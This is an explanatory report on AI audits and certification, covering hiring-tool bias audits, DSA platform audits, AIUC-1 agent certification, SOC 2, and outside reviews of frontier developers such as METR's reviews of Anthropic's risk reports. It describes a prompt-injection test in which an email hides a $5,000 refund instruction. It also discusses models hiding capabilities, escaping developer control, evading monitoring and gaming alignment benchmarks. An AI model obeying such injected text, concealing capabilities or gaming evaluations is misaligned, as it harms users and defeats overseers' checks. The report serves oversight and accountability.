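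Getting the data was often the hardest part. The employer has the legal duty, but the vendor usually holds the data and may refuse to share them or cite a non-disclosure agreement. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) similarly notes that the rules leave auditors to work out how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. One auditor interviewed said of a client's dataset that "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but would not do so.

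Some practices broke the rules outright. A few employers had another department do the audit and called that independent. Auditors also described colleagues guessing people's race or sex from their names, and one client with no data on sex assumed that half of its applicants were women.

Most of the interviewees still liked the idea of the law, and one described it as a flawed but necessary first attempt. The law also had some effect on companies. Auditors reported that some clients began to document their AI systems properly, and one employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. Nobody knows whether applicants were treated more fairly as a result, because there are no comparable figures from before the law or from the employers that publish nothing. The Ada Lovelace Institute, summarising the interviews, concluded that the law had "resoundingly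 failed" to create a robust system of third-party audits that made hiring fairer.

### The Comptroller's audit and the city's response

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the Department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

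The Department relies mainly on complaints, so the auditors tested whether a complaint would reach it. They called the city's 311 hotline with complaints about hiring tools, and 75 per cent of the calls did not reach the Department. The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer that was allegedly breaking the law.

The Comptroller's staff also rechecked the Department's review of 32 companies that had published bias audits. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the Department had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential ones in the same material, concerning the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and publication. The Department did not use its workbook for such reviews or ask the city's technology office for help, though both were available.

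The 32 companies came from lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had published, so they had already done at least part of what the law requires. The review could not catch employers that had published nothing, and the worst violations are likely to be among those employers.

The Department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, staff training, checks on whether employers repeat their audits each year, and interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to look for violators unless it received complaints, to study why it gets so few complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

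"No evidence of widespread non-compliance" is a weak defence from an agency that rarely looked for any and relied on complaints from applicants, who may not know that a tool ranked them. There is also some disagreement about what the Department may do. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively, while the Comptroller's staff concluded that it can and seldom does. (Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a consultancy that sells these audits and so gains from stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's on the main numbers.)

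In 2026, Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the agency's commissioner, and the city gave it more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to expect tougher enforcement and to list their automated hiring tools. In October, Levine set out a strategy for AI that stresses enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. With more staff, the agency should receive complaints and have someone competent read the audits. The extra staff will do less about unpublished audits as long as employers decide for themselves whether they need an audit.

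### Audits of the largest platforms under the DSA

Article 37 of the DSA avoids that problem because the European Commission designates the very large platforms and search engines by name, so a missing audit is plainly a violation. Each must have an independent organisation check every year whether it complies with all its duties under the DSA. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) quotes the required standard as "a reasonable level of assurance", an accountancy term for high but not absolute confidence.

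A DSA audit also covers much more than a New York bias audit, which measures one property of one tool. It covers everything from how a platform handles illegal content to how it assesses its risks to society. Unlike Local Law 144, the DSA requires the auditor to give an opinion, which can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) reproduces the relevant text, under which any opinion other than "positive" must come with specific measures for achieving compliance and a recommended deadline.

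The Commission added detailed rules on how to perform the audits. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) discusses a draft of these rules, which took three kinds of risk from financial auditing. Inherent risk is the chance that a service breaks a rule without safeguards. Control risk is the chance that the platform's own safeguards miss the problem, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too.

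Detection risk is considerable on a platform with millions of posts. If one post in 10,000 contains a certain kind of illegal content, an auditor who draws 100 posts at random has only about a 1 per cent chance of seeing an example, and so can learn almost nothing about how the platform deals with it. The auditor needs a far larger sample or one that concentrates on suspicious posts. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) discusses this choice of samples and its role in DSA audits.

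Large accounting firms did much of the DSA audit work. EY audited Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest, and KPMG audited TikTok. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), which studied first-wave reports on social media platforms, gives the title of KPMG's report as "Independent practitioner's assurance report". This is attestation in the accountants' sense, without ISO accreditation. When Groves and colleagues did their interviews, the consulting firms that offered DSA audits were not doing bias audits in New York. Smaller specialists such as Holistic AI, DCI and BABL AI wrote more than half of the published reports there.

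An accounting firm has experience with evidence, documentation and quality control, but it doesn't necessarily know how a recommendation algorithm affects teenagers, and its professional rules don't specify what a platform has to achieve. For instance, *Beyond the Checkbox* describes the DSA as requiring platforms to give users meaningful control over their recommendations. If a platform lets users switch off personalised recommendations only through a setting four menus deep, one auditor might consider that good enough, another might add comments, and a third might give a negative opinion.

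Without a shared benchmark, a negative opinion can result from a bad platform or a strict auditor, and counting negative opinions would not show which. A platform with a "positive" opinion may just have had a more lenient auditor.

The platforms also hire and pay their auditors, as AI providers do with notified bodies. Hartmann and colleagues worry about "audit capture", in which a large client uses its market power to influence an auditor. They reserve the term "third-party audit" for work by people who have no contract with the company, such as researchers and journalists. By that definition the DSA audits are second-party audits, although under ISO/IEC 17000 a paid outside auditor can be a third party.

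### How much accreditation would have helped

The biggest failure of New York's law was its coverage, because employers decide for themselves whether it applies to them. Weak enforcement made this worse. Nobody keeps a register, and an employer that discloses nothing faces only a small and unlikely penalty. Accrediting auditors would have fixed neither problem, since an employer that decides it needs no audit doesn't hire an auditor. Wright and colleagues would instead define covered tools by what they produce, such as a score or a ranking of applicants, regardless of how much weight the employer says it gives that output. Gerchick and colleagues add that employers should have to submit every audit to a public register.

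In the EU, coverage is clear and enforcement is stronger, because the Commission can open proceedings itself, as it did against the shopping platform Temu in 2024. The weak points of the DSA audits are the benchmarks and the auditors' dependence on their clients. Accreditation could help with that dependence by having outsiders review the auditors' work, but it would not supply the benchmarks.

In New York, accreditation would mainly have improved the quality of the audits. An assessor who watched an auditor at work would probably notice if scores were randomly generated or if the employer's own staff had done an audit presented as independent. Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024), in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, fear that competition among the organisations that train and credential AI auditors will lower standards, and they want policymakers to set minimum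 requirements.

An accreditation body could not have assessed New York's auditors against the law as it stood. Someone would first have had to write a standard that answered questions the rules leave open, such as how much missing data makes an audit worthless, what counts as acceptable test data, and which groups can serve as the comparison.

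## Private certificates for AI products and agents

Several private schemes sell certificates and reports that AI companies can show to customers who want to see them before signing a contract. A company whose biggest customer asks for a certificate has less choice than New York employers, who can avoid a bias audit by deciding that the law doesn't cover them. One of the newest schemes is AIUC-1, which covers AI agents, meaning systems that take actions such as issuing refunds or editing code.

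### What AIUC-1 requires

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up funded by venture capital, launched AIUC-1 in 2025. arc42's *AIUC-1*, an entry on a software-quality website, warns that the scheme is the commercial initiative of a single small company. Outside contributors to the scheme included the non-profit research organisation MITRE, the Cloud Security Alliance and a Stanford laboratory, according to Sensiba, an accounting firm that audits against AIUC-1. More than 250 security leaders from large companies also back the scheme.

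Cabahu's *axigetik*, a reseller's listing, counts 51 requirements in AIUC-1, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls. The requirements cover six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. They include keeping logs of what an agent does and telling users that they are dealing with an AI system, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) reports that AIUC reviews the text every quarter and that a revision in January 2026 added controls for agents that speak.

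Some AIUC-1 requirements are looser than others. According to CompliancePoint's summary, a company must "implement or document guardrails" against misuse for cyberattacks. Cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that documents alone are enough in parts of the safety and society areas. AIUC-1 also doesn't define "AI agent", so the company decides which agent to certify. A shop with one agent that answers questions and another that pays refunds could certify only the first, though the second can do more damage.

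### Tests, retests and auditors

The Cloud Security Alliance describes a four-to-eight-week process in which AIUC helps the client find and close gaps, then runs the technical tests. A separate audit firm examines the company's controls and writes a report, and AIUC issues the certificate. Sensiba says that the auditor must review the production code, configuration and logs. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor, by contrast, may never see the source code.

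The tests include thousands of hostile prompts. In one common attack, prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the agent will read. For example, a customer's email might contain an instruction to refund $5,000, written in white text on a white background, and the agent fails the test if it follows that instruction.

The accounting firm KPMG put its own document-reading agent through more than 900 technical tests, and a KPMG executive told CFO Dive that they found no critical or major vulnerabilities. KPMG also acknowledged that the certificate doesn't remove all risk. An agent that gives way to one attack in 1,000 would still have about a 41 per cent chance of resisting all of 900 randomly chosen attacks. A real attacker can keep trying and will probably choose attacks more cleverly than at random.

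An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, and the agent must be retested every three months to keep it, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide by Fin, which holds a certificate. Quarterly retesting suits agents because companies often replace the underlying model. A company could still switch models the day after a retest and run the new one for almost three months before AIUC tests it. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest retest results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

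AIUC itself approves the auditors. Schellman (2026) became the first approved auditor in February, and Sensiba (2026) moved from provisional to full status in November. BSI also offers the audit of operational controls (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). AIUC calls these firms "accredited", but no accreditation body such as ANAB or UKAS has accredited them for this work. BSI's accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 does not cover it.

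According to KPMG, certified companies include the legal AI company Harvey, the coding companies Cursor and Lovable, and Fin. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the finance software company BlackLine was certified in November. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) has listed AIUC-1 certificates in its public STAR Registry since June, so a buyer can check whether a company holds one. These announcements don't give the total number of certificates.

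### The link to insurance

AIUC also sells insurance against losses that agents cause, which Mindgard explains is an optional purchase after certification. Fini's *AIUC-1*, a vendor's guide, misleadingly concludes from this insurance that a certified agent carries a financial guarantee. A customer who wants that protection needs to see the policy, including its limits and exclusions.

Insurers could eventually create much of the demand for certificates by requiring them or by charging certified companies less, but there is little sign of this so far. *Does AI need its own insurance market?* (Snape, 2026) reports that dedicated AI policies are gaining ground, but much of the risk still falls under ordinary cyber, professional liability and directors' policies. Zeltser considers demand from buyers the clearest reason for a company to get certified.

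### How an accounting firm produces a SOC 2 report

Business customers in the United States have asked software suppliers for SOC 2 reports for much longer. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes the criteria that licensed independent accountants use to assess a company's controls over its information systems (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*).

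The company first writes a description of its system and asserts that its controls meet the criteria, which must cover security and can also cover availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. An accounting firm then gathers evidence and gives its opinion. In a type 1 report, the opinion covers whether the company had suitably designed controls in place on a particular date. A type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months.

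Suppose a company's rule is to cut off departing employees' access within 24 hours. For a type 1 report dated 30 June, the accountant checks that the procedure exists and would meet that deadline if followed. For a type 2 report on the six months to 30 June, the accountant might pick 25 of the 80 people who left and look up when each lost access. If two of the 25 could still log in a week later, the report lists this as an exception. If the failures are serious enough, the accountant qualifies the opinion, but the company still gets a report.

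A SOC 2 report is therefore an attestation in the accountants' sense, so "SOC 2 certified" is the wrong term. The accounting firm answers to the state board that licenses it, and another accounting firm normally reviews a sample of its work every three years. This peer review is a real check, but the reviewer mostly reads finished files, whereas accreditation assessors examine a certifier's competence for a stated scope and watch its auditors at work.

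A SOC 2 report also does not show how an AI agent behaves. A company could manage its passwords perfectly and still sell an agent that pays $5,000 to anyone who hides the right instruction in an email.

### The joint offering from AICPA and AIUC

In October 2026, AICPA and AIUC announced a combined product to fill that gap. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as assurance for AI agents that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1. According to Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026), the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. It is still a pilot, and the Journal of Accountancy, AICPA's own magazine, expects the full launch in early 2027.

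The pairing makes sense because AIUC-1 covers the agent and SOC 2 covers the company behind it. The pairing also gives AIUC access to a licensed profession with a disciplinary system. But the profession's peer review covers accounting firms, and AIUC is not one. Unless the pilot changes AIUC-1's rules, nobody outside AIUC will check whether the standard's technical tests are hard enough.

AICPA is revising its half at the same time. *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that comments on the new SOC 2 criteria are open until 15 January 2027. AICPA has also proposed changes to the criteria for a company's description of its system. The underlying attestation standards will take longer to change. Bright Defense expects stronger provisions on evidence and risk assessment (*AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2*, 2026). The proposed version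 would apply only from 15 June 2029, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Public Comment on Proposed Updates to Attestation Standards*.

### The allegations against Delve

Those revisions follow a scandal over SOC 2 reports. Delve, a start-up valued at $300 million, sells software that helps companies prepare for audits. In March 2026, an anonymous whistleblower accused it in *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) of faking evidence and writing auditors' conclusions for them. The whistleblower also called the audit firms "certification mills" that approved whatever they received.

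The evidence came largely from a leaked spreadsheet with links to draft reports. *The Delve Scandal*, by Captain Compliance, another compliance vendor, describes an analysis of 494 SOC 2 reports in which conclusions were already filled in. It adds that customers paid as little as $6,000 to $15,000 for packages that could also include other certificates. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes further allegations that some conclusions existed before the review period ended and that reports marked controls as effective when evidence was missing.

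Delve denies the claims. It says it does not issue reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates. The law blog Workplace Privacy Report treated the matter as unresolved. Several clients, including Lovable, announced a move to a rival platform before it was resolved, according to Inc.'s *The Delve scandal*.

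Templates could explain why many reports share the same wording, but not why a test result was written before the test period ended, if that allegation is true. If Delve is right that the auditors alone are responsible, the case is more worrying for SOC 2, because licensed firms would have signed hundreds of reports without doing the work. Peer review is slow to catch this, since a new accounting firm can operate for well over a year before its first review.

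Accountants had reasons to worry beyond this one company. The Journal of Accountancy has reported warnings from the profession that promises of "fast and easy" SOC reports threaten their credibility, and AICPA has given peer reviewers guidance on the risks in SOC 2 work. In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, Oliver partly blames customers for turning the report into "a checkbox exercise". Buyers who check only whether a report exists give suppliers no reason to pay for a careful one.

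### IEEE CertifAIEd and certificates for auditors

IEEE, a professional association of engineers, runs a scheme called CertifAIEd that assesses the ethics of an AI system. Its criteria cover transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. An assessor first decides which criteria matter for how the system is used, then checks the developer's or user's evidence against them. IEEE trains and authorises the assessors itself. The City of Vienna was an early holder of the certificate, but there are few public examples, and the scheme comes up much less often in software sales than SOC 2.

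Other certificates go to people. ISACA, an association of IT auditors, offers its Advanced in AI Audit credential to people who already hold a recognised audit qualification and pass an exam on AI governance, AI operations and audit techniques. Volunteers at the non-profit ForHumanity write audit criteria for particular laws and uses, and the organisation certifies people who pass its exams on those criteria. Each organisation decides who passes its own exam. These credentials are some evidence that an auditor knows the subject, but they don't show that the auditor did a good job for a particular client. There is little public evidence that buyers of AI ask for either credential.

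Certificate titles can also be misread. The training company AI CERTs has a joint certificate with the Institute of Internal Auditors that teaches auditors to use AI in their work, a different skill from auditing an AI system.

| Scheme | Audit object | Test of the system itself | Who oversees the assessor | What outsiders can see | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent and the controls around it | Yes, at least every quarter | AIUC | A register entry, and the report if the company shares it | The company |
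| SOC 2 | A company's controls over its information system | Of the controls, not of an agent's behaviour | State boards and peer reviewers | Usually nothing unless the company shares the report | The company |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | An AI system's ethical qualities | Mainly a review of evidence | IEEE | The mark | The developer or user |
| ISACA's AI audit credential | A person's knowledge | No | ISACA | The person's credential | The auditor or employer |
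| ForHumanity's auditor certificate | A person's knowledge of its criteria | No | ForHumanity | The person's credential | The auditor or employer |

### Who loses when a certificate is worthless

AIUC earns more when more companies want its certificate, and companies prefer a certificate they can get. AIUC writes the requirements, helps clients meet them, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. ISO/IEC 42006 would bar an ISO/IEC 42001 certifier from advising its clients in this way. Zeltser cites the security commentator Zack Korman, who sees a conflict of interest at every step, and compares the arrangement with the credit rating agencies whose clients paid for inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

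AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money when a certified agent causes a loss. This is a better answer than most certifiers could give, but the strength of the incentive depends on how much of the loss AIUC bears. Suppose that certifying a doubtful agent earns AIUC $50,000 in fees and adds $200,000 to expected claims. If AIUC pays all the claims itself, it can expect to lose $150,000 by certifying the agent. If other insurers cover 90 per cent of them, AIUC's share is $20,000 and it can expect to gain $30,000. If the client buys no policy, AIUC pays no claims.

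Insurance also works only for harm that leads to a claim. A stolen refund probably leads to one, but a wrongful rejection by an AI hiring agent often doesn't.

Reputation is the other restraint, and it is stronger for AIUC than for accounting firms, because a scandal over AIUC-1 would hurt AIUC, its only owner. A small accounting firm that sells careless SOC 2 reports keeps the fees but shares the reputational damage with every other firm that issues them. Each firm therefore has a reason to be less careful than the profession would like, so SOC 2 depends heavily on peer review and licensing boards to catch the worst work.

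AIUC could answer much of the criticism while keeping its standard. An outside accreditation body could approve the auditors, and a laboratory with no stake in the fees could repeat a sample of the tests. AIUC could also publish how many agents fail at the first attempt, before it helps the client fix the problems.

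## Outside audits of the leading AI companies

Many of the agents that AIUC-1 covers run on models from a few developers, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Outsiders examine these models and, more recently, the developers themselves, but no accredited standard covers the work. Each developer negotiates a separate contract with each evaluator. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that the public rarely sees the terms and that the developer can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

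### Testing a model and auditing its developer

A tester gives a model tasks and records what it does. For example, the tester might send 300 different requests for help with a biological weapon and find that the developer's filters block them all. If the requests are typical of what attackers would try, the tester can be about 95 per cent confident that no more than 1 in 100 such requests would get through. The result applies to that version of the model with those filters switched on.

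An auditor of the developer would also ask where the filters run. Over eleven months ending in April 2026, Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats without its bioweapon filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. No amount of testing the public version of Claude would have revealed this, because the gap was in the contractor chats.

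Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole company by one part examined in isolation. A model can also do harm before its developer releases it, or if the developer never does. In early 2026, the non-profit evaluator METR ran a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risk that such agents could start operating outside their developer's control.

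### What AVERI means by an audit

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, is the fullest proposal so far for audits of leading developers. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Some of the co-authors work for organisations that could sell or carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and AIUC. These co-authors have an interest in demand for audits, but they also know better than most what the work involves.

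Under the paper's definition, third parties use "deep, secure access to non-public information" to verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. These standards include regulations, the industry's best practices and the developer's own policies. This definition is looser than the ISO/IEC 17000 definition of an audit, because a young industry's best practices may not be written down before the audit starts.

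The paper fills some of this gap by letting auditors define their own measures and criteria, rather than having to accept the company's. They can then follow up a problem that nobody expected. But two auditors could choose different measures, which would make their findings on two companies hard to compare.

The audits would cover four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks
- unintended behaviour, including a system that pursues the wrong goal
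- theft of or tampering with models and data
- wider social effects, such as addiction to AI.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate lasts three years, but findings about an AI model can go out of date within days. Auditors would therefore state the assumptions each finding depends on, and the finding would lapse when those assumptions stop being true. They would periodically review matters that change slowly, such as governance, and do an extra review after a major release or a serious incident. They would use automated monitoring for things that change constantly.

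### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two audits can reach the same conclusion from very different evidence. The paper's AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-1 as the best of current practice. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the whole company. At AAL-3, they make still fewer assumptions. At AAL-4, they can rule out that the company has deceived them about anything important.

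Auditors get more access as the level and scope of the audit increase. This can include access to the model's internals, the training process, records of the company's computing use and decisions, and interviews with staff.

For example, a developer might claim that it monitors everything its AI agents do internally. At AAL-1, an auditor might test the monitoring software on sample cases and accept the developer's word that it runs everywhere. At AAL-2, an auditor might interview engineers and compare the monitoring logs with records of computer use. To reach AAL-4, the auditor would also have to show that those records left out none of the developer's computers.

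The paper recommends AAL-1 now for all frontier developers, which it defines as those whose models are no more than a year behind the best. It sets AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the frontier. The two highest levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and the paper calls for research and pilots to make them feasible. For now, even a good audit requires some trust in the developer and offers the least protection against one that sets out to deceive.

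### Independence and payment

The paper proposes that auditors disclose their financial relationships. Standard terms of engagement would stop developers from shopping around for a favourable auditor. People moving between industry and audit roles, in either direction, would have a cooling-off period.

The hardest problem is how auditors are paid. A certifier with 400 clients that pay equal fees loses 0.25 per cent of its income when one leaves, but an auditor whose only clients are four leading developers, also paying equal fees, would lose 25 per cent. Disclosure and standard terms don't remove the resulting pressure to keep each client. Brundage and colleagues therefore call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. For instance, developers could pay into a common fund and let a third party assign the auditors.

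Long cooling-off periods would also worsen the existing shortage of auditors. Many of the people who understand how leading developers train and monitor their models are current or recent employees of those developers, and a long wait would keep some of them out of auditing.

### Cost, secrecy and too few auditors

Deep audits take a long time and require highly paid people. The paper proposes matching the level of assurance to the stakes, automating procedures where possible and investing in making the higher levels cheaper. It also recommends that governments require audits when they buy AI, which would give developers a commercial reason to pay for them.

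Developers also have good reasons to keep some information secret, since competitors could use details of training and thieves could use details of security. The paper proposes letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. AI tools could summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive even for that. The public would get a summary or a redacted report, while the board, executives and in some cases regulators would get the full report.

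Companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and hired security testers, so the general idea is sound. The plan's use of AI summaries is riskier, especially if the developer under audit built the model that writes them.

The paper has several replies to the shortage of auditors. Organisations could form consortia or subcontract, so that no single one needs expertise in everything. A new accreditation programme would offer tiers and specialties, and legal safe harbours would protect people who do audits and safety research in good faith. (The paper also proposes a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees auditors of listed American companies.)

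More auditors won't help much where there is nothing definite to audit, and Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that this is true of loss of control, the risk that AI systems escape human direction. Cotra finds developers' claims about this risk too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Cotra wants outsiders to investigate important questions and publish as much evidence as possible, "like doing science", before anyone tries to certify compliance.

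Brundage and colleagues' definition allows such investigations, because it lets auditors set their own criteria. Cotra's objection applies mainly to the other half of the definition, the verification of claims. An auditor can check whether filters run on every contractor chat, but it is much harder to check a claim that a model probably has no hidden bad intentions, and developers' risk reports depend on claims of that kind.

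### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August 2026 that covered the period to 15 July. In it, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low". The estimate mainly concerned two models, Mythos 5 and an unreleased model it calls Model 2.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the estimate with eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which they would need to do serious harm unnoticed. The report also claims that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that undetected severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist.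 Another claim is that the company has considered the right threats.

The claims work as successive lines of defence, because a catastrophe would require a model that had harmful aims, could act on them secretly and got past the safeguards. The report's overall conclusion can therefore be reassuring even if one defence is weak.

On 20 October, METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes call the review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on the internal version of the report. METR had more information for some earlier reviews. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied internal materials and written answers and let METR interview staff. For a March 2026 review, METR (2026) received five passages that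 Anthropic had withheld from the public, along with answers to about two dozen questions.

Anthropic had the right to veto the October review and to redact any part of it, but did neither. After Anthropic commented on the draft, METR made minor changes to wording and method but did not change its conclusions.

### What METR concluded

METR thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. The reviewers gave less weight to the company's safeguards and to how it had trained the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

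The headline agreement leaves out most of this. If the risk is low because the models can't yet do much harm unnoticed, the conclusion will weaken as developers release more capable models, even if nothing else changes. The public version would have given outside experts too favourable an impression of the monitoring, and METR could correct it only because it had read the internal version.

The doubt about detection matters a great deal, as some invented figures show. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of being high-risk. One method gives a "low" rating to 95 per cent of low-risk models but also to 60 per cent of high-risk ones, so a "low" rating only reduces the chance that the model is high-risk from 10 to about 7 per cent. If a better method gave that rating to the same share of low-risk models but to just 5 per cent of high-risk ones, a "low" rating would reduce the chance to about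 0.6 per cent.

METR's review also covered only one part of the risk report. The contractor chats without filters appear in another part, on chemical and biological weapons, which The Next Web considers the most serious in the document. A reader could easily mistake METR's agreement for a verdict on the whole company.

### More access, and more redactions

On 15 October, five days before METR published this review, Anthropic announced new terms for future ones. It had also recently signed the White House Accord, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Under Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team receives access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff now have company equipment, desks and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic gave up its veto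 over publication (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026) but can still require redactions.

Two documents followed on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

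In the companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

Evaluators therefore learned more under the new terms, but readers had to take more on trust. That is a real loss because, as Cotra argues, outside scientists who can read the evidence can judge whether an evaluator did a good job, which makes it harder for a developer to get away with choosing a friendly one. Anthropic's worry about helping competitors is also reasonable, especially when the evidence concerns ways to speed up AI research. Showing the redacted evidence to a second evaluator would be one way to check METR's judgement without publishing the secrets.

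### What an accredited procedure could settle in advance

Finding some of the weaknesses that METR identified in an Anthropic report takes no special insight into AI. The report argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from a model automating research, and part of its evidence was a survey of how people used the model. In a review published in May 2026, METR (2026) criticised the survey's sample size, its framing and the coarseness of its questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

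METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. A standard could set a minimum sample size and a rule for missing answers, and any trained auditor could check that the company had followed them.

A standard could also require every audit report to state what the auditor saw, what the company withheld from the public, and whether the conclusions depended on that withheld information. It could let the company correct factual errors but not veto the report. METR negotiated some of these rights with Anthropic, but a smaller evaluator, or one dealing with a less willing developer, might get much weaker terms.

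Written rules can also cover an auditor's independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from work on Anthropic.

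Gyges is right about authority, since a voluntary arrangement lasts only as long as the company wants it to. But METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's evidence in public and disputed whether the company's models had stayed below its own threshold, so "no" is too strong. Accreditation would help by requiring METR to identify and manage these conflicts and having somebody else check that it did, but it would not give METR the power to enter a company that refused.

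Anthropic's report is a set of claims, so the closest match in the ISO/IEC 17000 family is probably ISO/IEC 17029, the standard for bodies that validate or verify claims. An accreditation body could assess an evaluator's competence and impartiality against this standard. Someone would still have to write criteria for judging a developer's claims about its models, and written rules alone would not be enough to judge them.

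No procedure can yet establish whether a model is hiding what it can do, or whether a company has considered every important threat. One company wrote down a threshold in advance, but people still disagreed about whether its models had crossed it. Such a threshold needs an agreed method of measurement.

Standardising a measure of misalignment too early could do harm. Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether a developer's training has only taught its models to do well on alignment benchmarks. If a standard required a passing score on one of those benchmarks, developers would have more reason to train for it, and a model could earn a certificate by learning the test. For now, it makes more sense to standardise independence, access and reporting, and to leave judgements about misalignment to experts who explain their reasoning.

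### External evaluators under the EU Code of Practice

The EU has gone a little further than private contracts. Its July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models, those with "systemic risk". It names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

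A developer that has signed this chapter must have independent external evaluators test a new model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. It can skip the external tests if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process, or if it looked for qualified evaluators early enough and found none. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days. A developer that finds no evaluators must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

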